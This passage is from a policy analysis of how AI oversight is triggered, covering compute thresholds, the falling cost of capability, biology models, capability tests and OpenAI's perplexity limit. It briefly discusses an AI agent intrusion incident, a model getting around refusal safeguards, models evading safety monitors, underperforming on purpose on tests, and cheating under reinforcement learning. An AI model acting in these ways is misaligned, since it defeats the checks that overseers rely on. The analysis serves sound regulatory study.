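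The FRONTIER Act also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, but only if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by the same threshold as in California of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That high bar makes more sense here than for a reporting duty, because a mistaken suspension does far more harm than an unnecessary report. The standard for mitigating risk also depends on consequences. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), mitigation is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Act thus uses compute to determine whom it covers and an estimate of harm to determine what they must do.

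### Which rules would have covered the intrusion

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that clearly raised the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting on its own, even if no one was injured. But it had the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as SB 53, so Wiener is right only if the model was above it.

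The table shows when each rule would have required OpenAI to report:

| Rule | Model above 10^26 FLOP | Model below 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only under the deception clause | No |
| SB 1047 | Probably | No |
| SB 53 with Anthropic's line of 10^25 | Only under the deception clause | Only under the deception clause, and only above 10^25 |
| SB 53 without the injury condition for loss of control | Yes | No |
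| Both changes to SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if above 10^25 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Depends on its incident definition | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes | No |
| California's November recommendations | Probably | Probably, if the new reporting duty applies to all developers |

Removing the injury condition is the most useful change for this incident, and it has little downside. Lowering the compute line alone would have made almost no difference here, although it matters for the models McCandlish described. Legislators would need to make both changes to hear about the next intrusion regardless of which model causes it.

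An earlier report might have helped. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May had counted as an incident, the report would have been due by 15 June at the latest, 11 days before the period the outside researchers examined began. The state could then have asked OpenAI what it was doing to contain its agents, but it could not have ordered the company to stop. SB 53 also exempts these reports from public records requests, so the public learned more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure than it would have from a confidential report.

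The state instead sued OpenAI on 16 November, with Attorney General Rob Bonta alleging that the company's lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices, Huo reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). General laws on negligence and business practices have no compute threshold, so a state can use them against a developer of any size. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents that voluntary investigators agreed not to ask for. But this lawsuit began about four months after the intrusion, and if the attack was foreseeable, OpenAI's safeguards should have been examined before the test.

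## DeepSeek, biology models and the falling cost of capability

Better methods let Anthropic build frontier models below California's line, and a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP lets more through every year.

In late 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that a training run far below the legal thresholds could produce a model close to the leading American ones. Biology models raise a different problem, since a specialised model may be able to do harm even if training it never took much compute.

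### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training bill in hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and prices each hour at $2:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
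| Later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The total is a notional rent for the final training run, though people often quote it as the cost of building V3. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would have cost $61 million, 11 times the published figure. The total also leaves out the cost of earlier research and experiments, and of a DeepSeek model from the R1 series whose outputs helped teach V3 to reason.

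Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes, but the hours are plausible. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for every token of training text. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

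6 × (37×10^9) × (14.8×10^12) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

Spread over 2.788 million hours, that is about 3.3×10^14 operations a second per chip, a little below the rate assumed earlier for an H100.

V3 therefore used a third of the EU's compute threshold and a thirtieth of California's. SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would not have covered V3, whose training cost was an eighteenth of that, and might not have covered it even if the cost of buying the chips had been included.

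More expensive models were hardly better than V3. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many hours as V3 and on a better chip, yet *Rethinking LLM Advancement* rates its performance as comparable or worse. Meta put Llama's training at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, so the EU's compute threshold covered Llama but not V3, despite their similar performance. On a combined score from SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, V3 got 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, got 95.5. DeepSeek's own tests also put V3 roughly level with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it scored lower on English factual knowledge and slightly lower than Claude on software engineering.

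In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, which had first been released only months earlier. DeepSeek later said the extra training cost $294,000, not including the cost of developing V3.

### Cheap and open models in late 2026

DeepSeek published the weights of both models, so anyone can download and run them. Other Chinese developers do the same, and their models have kept improving without using much more compute. The table uses data from Epoch AI, whose capabilities index combines many tests into one score. Its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

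| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Score | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0×10^24 | 142 | No | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146 | No | No |
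| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. Even if Epoch AI overestimated Grok 4's compute fivefold, the ratio would still be about 17 to 1. Part of the difference may be that xAI used its chips inefficiently.

GPT-5 is the more awkward case for California because it was the best model available when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, yet it was probably below the law's compute threshold.

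By late 2026, the best open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match the scores of the best closed models. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. These figures may understate the gap, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

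The gap is also wider in hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, was about as good at hacking as closed models had been six or seven months earlier. Even so, in a separate experiment, GLM-5.3 built working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped.

Open-weight models aren't necessarily cheap to train. Epoch AI's data don't include training compute for later open models such as Kimi K2.6, and Moonshot's newer K3 is very large. Some of the newest open models may have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

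### What the FLOP count leaves out

Developers have several ways to get more ability from the operations that a law counts. The 2023 executive order, the EU's AI Act and SB 53 treat them differently:

| Source of ability | 2023 order | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | No | No | No |
| Training of a stronger model that teaches this one | Unclear | Unclear | Not mentioned |
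| Generating artificial training data | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Computing at the time of use | No | No | No |
| Original training of a model the developer builds on | Unclear | Unclear if both models are below the line | Yes |

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. V3 uses a design called mixture of experts, which activates only the parts of the model that suit each token. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes a change Moonshot made to the connections between a model's layers, which gave the same performance with 20% less training compute. With this change, a developer planning a run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP could train an equally capable model with 9.6×10^25 and fall below California's threshold without trying to avoid the law. Better data has the same effect,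 since a model learns more from a well-chosen text than from a random web page.

Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, can save much more compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a teacher took 2×10^26 FLOP and a student takes 2×10^25. A law that counts only the student's training would leave out the larger run, which produced most of the ability. If one company trained both, California's law already covers it because of the teacher. If another company trained the student on outputs it bought, the law may cover neither that company nor its model. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a European version of the gap, in which a company offers only the student in the EU.

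In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose that regulators account for a compute saving of up to tenfold when a developer reuses a model this way. The student above would then count as 2×10^26. This correction is crude, but better than ignoring the teacher. However, a regulator would need to know that a teacher existed, and text copied from a chatbot carries no reliable label of its source.

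The laws count most of the compute used in reinforcement learning for reasoning, but give it too little weight. Epoch AI cites R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1. Its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which used only a fifth as much compute as V3's initial training. Adding the two stages together treats each operation as equally useful, although the last sixth of them accounted for most of the final score on this test. The laws also leave out the compute for training reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning.

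A count made before training can't include the compute a model will use to answer questions, because users decide how long it works on them. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually make up for 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, such an answer would cost $1 to $10. That is too expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users, but a criminal with one important question could easily afford it. Tools such as web search and programming software also make a model more capable without additional training.

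Reusing an existing model is cheaper than training one from scratch. A developer can fine-tune a downloaded model, or enlarge it and continue training, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20% to 76% of the compute. SB 53 deals with this fairly well by counting the compute used for both the original training and later changes. But a start-up that uses 2×10^24 FLOP to modify a model like Kimi K2.5 reaches a total of only 7.8×10^24, far below California's threshold.

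The entry is marked "Disputed" because the 2023 order was read in two ways. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted, while Epoch AI read the order as adding up both stages of training. The order was revoked before the question was settled.

### How fast a fixed line decays

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a developer needs

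10^26 ÷ r^t

to get what once took 10^26. The requirement falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log10(r) years. With r = 3, a common older estimate, that takes 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 years. A model that would have been just at California's line could then be just at the EU's.

The best current estimate is that the cost of reaching a given AI capability falls tenfold a year. Researcher Anson Ho makes this guess after reviewing earlier studies in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), and he gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold, a system that costs just enough to meet a spending threshold this year could be matched next year for a tenth of that amount.

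| Estimate | Fall per year | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | 3.3 years | 2.5×10^25 |
| Older estimate | 3× | 2.1 years | 1.1×10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1.3 years | 2.8×10^24 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1 year | 1.0×10^24 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50× | 7 months | 4.0×10^22 |

The sixfold estimate shows why the range is so wide. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability using their results on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

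ability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differed in size but not in recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold. But using only the Llama 2 family gives fourfold, and using only Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. The whole estimate depends on a dozen models from one company.

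Other researchers get different numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two to six times a year. At the other extreme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute. That method suits the question of when followers will catch up, but it relies on very few models per level. Single pairs can give absurd results: GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with perhaps a fifth of the compute, which would imply a 240-million-fold improvement a year.

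Even tenfold is hard to believe over long periods. Ho points out that it implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose designs are fairly similar. Better data and distillation explain part of the measured gain. Another part may appear only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over a decade with its own finding that the gain could be as low as twentyfold at 10^16 FLOP. If this pattern holds at the scale of modern models, a laboratory with few chips benefits less from new methods than the averages suggest. The experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, though, so this conclusion is tentative.

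The uncertainty matters less to a legislator than it seems, because even at the slowest rate in the table, twofold a year, a law that nobody updates will be off by a factor of ten in just over three years.

The price of running a model is separate and has fallen even faster. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, with rates for other milestones ranging from 9 to 900. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold for two sets of mathematics problems. These prices also reflect competition, profit margins and cheaper chips. Using 40 in the formula above would therefore be a mistake, since it would imply that 10^26 becomes 10^25 in under eight months, which the data do not show. Epoch AI's description of R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost also mainly compares what users paid. Falling prices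 weaken a training threshold indirectly, by making it cheaper to compensate for weak training with long reasoning.

### Biology models and the 10^23 line

DeepSeek needed years of progress in methods to get below the threshold, but scientists showed in 2022 that a specialised model could be worrying without that progress. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes their test at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. They wanted to know whether a model that normally proposed molecules for new medicines could propose toxic ones instead. In under six hours, on the company's own server, it produced 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents and new molecules that the software predicted would be at least as poisonous.

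The scientists made none of the molecules. A prediction of toxicity may be wrong, and turning a design into a weapon takes chemicals, equipment and skill that a computer doesn't provide. But the test showed that the design step needed very little computing, so such a system would fall far below any threshold meant for frontier models.

The 2023 executive order partly addressed this problem. Besides its general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, it set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and proteins. By the conversion used earlier, a training run at the lower threshold costs about $190,000 at October 2026 prices. Adding this threshold improved on using a single number because it took account of what a model was trained on as well as how much computing it used. A developer also knows both before training starts.

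But the order probably would not have covered the drug-design model even if it had been trained with a thousand times more compute, because a model of small molecules learns from chemical structures, not biological sequences. The word "primarily" left another gap, for general models whose training data included a large minority of biological data.

The line did cover the largest biology models that followed. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, from 2024, used about 1.1×10^24 FLOP. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.2×10^24 FLOP. Both figures are more than ten times the biology line but well below 10^25. The order that set the biology line has since been revoked, and neither the EU's compute line nor California's covers these models.

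In early 2025, Epoch AI found safeguards against misuse in only about 3% of some 375 biology models. Many of the others don't need them, because they do things like predict the shape of a protein. The developers of two large models, ESM3 and Evo 2, removed some data on viruses from training as a precaution. This suggests a weakness in any size-based rule for biology models, because large projects attract attention and have staff to think about misuse, whereas a university group with a small model may have neither.

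A lower compute threshold would not fix this. A training run of 10^21 FLOP costs about $1,900, so a threshold set there would cover many harmless academic projects. The questions suggested earlier, about a model's training data and what it can design, would work better if they focused on toxins and dangerous viruses. Someone would still have to define "dangerous" narrowly enough to avoid burdening vaccine researchers with paperwork.

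### Early warning from the largest laboratories

Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably answer the DeepSeek case by pointing out that V3 matched models that already existed. If new abilities appear first in well-funded laboratories, a regulator who watches those laboratories learns what cheaper models will do next and has some time to prepare. Distillation fits this account because it trains a model on the outputs of an existing one. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, likewise says these models are in "a state of perpetual catch-up".

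Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the claim about laboratories. In September, the top three models in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap in resources is also large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that a major Huawei data centre in China has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

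The evidence for the claim about compute thresholds is weaker. Grok 4 crossed 10^26 operations about 200 days before Kimi K2.5 matched its capabilities, so California's threshold would have given useful warning if the law had been in force. But GPT-5 was more capable than Grok 4 and probably below the threshold, as were most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. The leading companies were the right ones to watch, but the size of an individual training run was a poor way to identify their best models.

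Lowering the threshold helps only if the state does it often. If the cost of a given capability falls tenfold a year, a threshold revised annually will be ten times too high just before each revision. To keep it within a factor of two, the state would have to revise it about every three and a half months. The research-spending threshold described earlier would need fewer revisions.

None of this gives early warning about biology models, because a university or start-up can build a small specialised tool without a larger version appearing first.

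Any warning the state gets is short. Under SB 53, developers normally send the state summaries of internal risks every three months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind the frontier. A summary written soon after a new ability appears could still reach the state in time, but one written at the end of the quarter might arrive when anyone can already download a model with the same ability.

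## Capability as the trigger: two tests from 2026

If a cheap model can match an expensive one, a regulator could base oversight on what the finished model can do, regardless of what it cost to train. Such a capability trigger might cover any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help, whether its training took 10^24 operations or 10^27.

A capability trigger is tied more directly to danger than a compute threshold is, and cheaper training methods don't make it outdated. Unlike a consequence-based trigger, it doesn't require anyone to predict how each customer will use the model. But it would not have covered software as simple as Robodebt's.

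Developers already set capability thresholds for their own models, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish theirs. Two efforts in 2026 went beyond thresholds that each developer sets for itself. The US government forced two models off the market because they might help hackers, and OpenAI proposed limits that rival laboratories would share.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

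In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. This helped prompt President Trump to issue Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order asks developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the clause stating that the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

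On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, three days earlier. Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

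The department does not seem to have relied on a test. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that another company had apparently warned the department that foreign adversaries could exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding security flaws. The executive order's test did not exist yet, because agencies had until 1 August to design it.

The warning was about Anthropic's safeguards, since the government had known about the underlying ability since April. A model may be able to write an attack but refuse to, and anyone who gets around the refusal gets the full ability. A capability trigger therefore has to specify whether testers switch the safeguards off. Testing without safeguards is the safer basis for deciding which models need scrutiny because it shows the worst case. Tests with safeguards on show what an ordinary customer gets,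 which can change as soon as someone publishes a workaround.

The best defence of the government is that it acted quickly. If a model already in public use can help someone shut down a hospital, officials shouldn't have to wait two months for a benchmark. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly criticises the new system, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

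Without a published test, Anthropic had no standard to meet, and outsiders could not judge whether the loophole justified 19 days off the market. A tip from another company is also easy to abuse as a trigger, because that company may be a competitor.

The lack of a test also hurt the government's credibility. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center notes that the June order raised questions about whether this feud had played a part, though the administration's allies denied that it had. With a published test, the government could have shown that it would treat any company the same way.

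### A secret test for a voluntary review

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the executive order uses a classified benchmark of hacking abilities to determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the order does not define the term. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations calls defining it the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out.

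The order covers a narrow set of abilities. If agencies followed its wording, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

Developers cannot run a classified test themselves, so a company may have to give the government its model to find out whether the government wants to review it. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's list of questions without a public answer still included which models the framework covers.

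How voluntary the review is depends on what happens to a company that refuses. On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July. In a story reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), CNBC reported that officials were also deciding which companies could have early access to new models. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases by private companies.

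That may be formally true, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. Conner calls the result "de facto" licensing, which seems fair, though an ordinary licence would at least come with published conditions and a way to appeal. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) similarly criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

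Amid this uncertainty, some in the industry began to wish for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Biden's compute threshold was crude, but a developer could work out whether it applied before buying any chips.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a published list of hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to fail them. These reasons don't apply to the rule about who has to take the test. An article on Tech Policy Press sensibly suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether the government will review them.

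### How perplexity works

OpenAI's proposal uses perplexity, a single number that every laboratory already calculates. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for this measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested perplexity as a shared measure.

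Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the next three tokens are ones to which it gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

- Multiply the probabilities: 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64
- Take the cube root, because there are three tokens: 1/4
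- Turn it upside down: 4

The perplexity is 4, so the model did as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model might have given the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the loss discussed earlier. The two models in the example have losses of 1.39 and 0.92. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The table converts Pachocki's figures, assuming that he uses natural logarithms:

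| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Perplexity has two advantages over training compute and capability tests. It improves when a developer finds a better method as well as when it buys more chips, so a limit based on perplexity would stay current as methods improve, unlike California's line. For this reason, an employee of the research group METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), considers it a much better basis for a limit than compute alone. Perplexity is also available early, because a developer can forecast the loss before training, watch it fall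 during pretraining, and stop before it reaches the limit.

However, nobody can tell from a loss of 0.70 what the model will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. OpenAI learned that 0.76 was enough for new mathematics by building a model that reached it. Nobody knows which loss would be enough for a model to escape its developer's control, so any limit would be partly a guess.

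Pachocki's next range begins only 0.06 below the level at which the mathematics appeared, so a measurement error of 0.02 would cover a third of that gap. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that its set of test data is small.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and supported sharing such data, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for a limit.

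The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Under a limit of 0.89, OpenAI would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, a much more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

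Mowshowitz points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit would therefore have missed most of the progress that came from teaching models to reason. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this shift would undermine rules based on the scale of pretraining.

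Kaplan concludes that a low loss can show that a model is at least fairly capable, but that a model with a high loss could still be far more capable than its loss suggests. A low loss is therefore a good reason to examine a model, but exempting models because their loss is high could miss capable ones.

Kaplan also argues that developers can shift the measured loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. The limit would be a minimum loss, so a developer trying to stay within it would need its model to predict the test text worse. It could, for example, leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later.

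Scores can differ even if nobody is cheating, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 1.13. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, but each laboratory also tests on its own private code. Kaplan says outsiders can therefore compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights.

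The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for results can learn to cheat to get them. This objection is serious because the limit would be meant to make AI safer.

Kaplan's figures show that a limit based on loss alone would not work, but OpenAI did not propose quite that. Kaplan's own summary of Pachocki's plan mentions limits based on loss "and other measurements", which OpenAI would have to specify. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

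In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Kaplan proposes three measures instead: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the laboratories would verify the results.

### Can capability tests work in time?

The table compares the three approaches on the qualities used to judge triggers earlier.

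| Quality | OpenAI's perplexity limit | Federal framework | Kaplan's three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks harm | Poorly, since it leaves out reinforcement learning | Possibly well for hacking | Better, especially the tests of evading monitors |
| Timing | During pretraining | Before release, if the developer cooperates | Mostly after training |
| Cost | Very low | High | High |
| Ease of gaming | Easy if each laboratory runs its own test | Harder, because the test is secret | A model could underperform on purpose |
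| Who measures | The developer | Government agencies | The developer, with outside auditors |

The main weakness of capability tests is timing. A finished model is tested after the developer has paid to train it, and perhaps after its staff have started using it. The government could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, a later test is almost useless as grounds for withdrawing it, because nobody can recall the copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

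Developers can reduce this problem by testing unfinished versions during training, as California's November review recommends. Perplexity could help schedule these tests. If a developer had to run a set of capability tests every time the loss fell by 0.02, it would test most often when the model was improving fastest in pretraining. It would still need a separate schedule for reinforcement learning, when the loss may hardly move.

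Tests can also understate what a model can do. Testers may have a few weeks, while users have years to find better prompts and connect the model to new tools. The full title of METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

This is partly because fixed tests stop distinguishing between models as scores rise. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. A trigger set at 80% would cover nearly every new model and could not show which was the most dangerous.

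A regulator can allow for tests that understate a model's ability by setting the trigger below the level that worries it. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improve by about 0.6 units a year on its original capability scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If users typically discover another half-year's worth of improvement after release, the trigger should be 0.3 units lower. This would cause more false alarms, but they matter less if crossing the trigger leads to further tests instead of a ban.

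The cost of testing every model is the strongest argument for using compute to decide which models must be tested. But the compute threshold would have to be much lower than California's, which would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP, combined with a rule covering every new model from the companies that spend the most on AI research, would catch more of the models worth testing.

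A public screen would also have made the June withdrawal easier to defend. Anthropic would have known before launching Fable 5 that the government would test it, and the Commerce Department could have compared the other company's warning with its own test result.

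## The European Union's mix of compute, uses and user numbers

Unlike the United States, the European Union (EU) publishes the threshold it uses to screen for powerful models. A developer that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and take on extra duties.

Compute is only one of the triggers for oversight in EU law. The AI Act also lists uses that count as high-risk whatever the software cost. A separate law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned tools that undress people in photographs. These tools are a good test of how the triggers work together because they range from tiny websites to Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's platform X.

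### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, according to the definition quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. The legal test is therefore capability, with compute as a proxy. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such abilities.

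The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. It must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to examine models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

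A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set out a formal process for this, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The developer must supply the evidence, which makes sense because it knows the model best.

GPT-4 shows why such a process is useful. OpenAI trained it with about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, and in 2023 it was among the best models. A company that trained an equally capable model today would exceed the threshold. But people can already download far better models for free, so the company could reasonably ask the Commission for an exemption.

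### Models below the line

Kimi K2.5, the Chinese open model described earlier, has the opposite problem. It is much more capable than GPT-4 but used only about 5.8×10^24 FLOP, so the presumption doesn't apply. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
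- the training compute, which the Commission may estimate from the cost, time or energy used
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including how independently the model can act and what tools it can use
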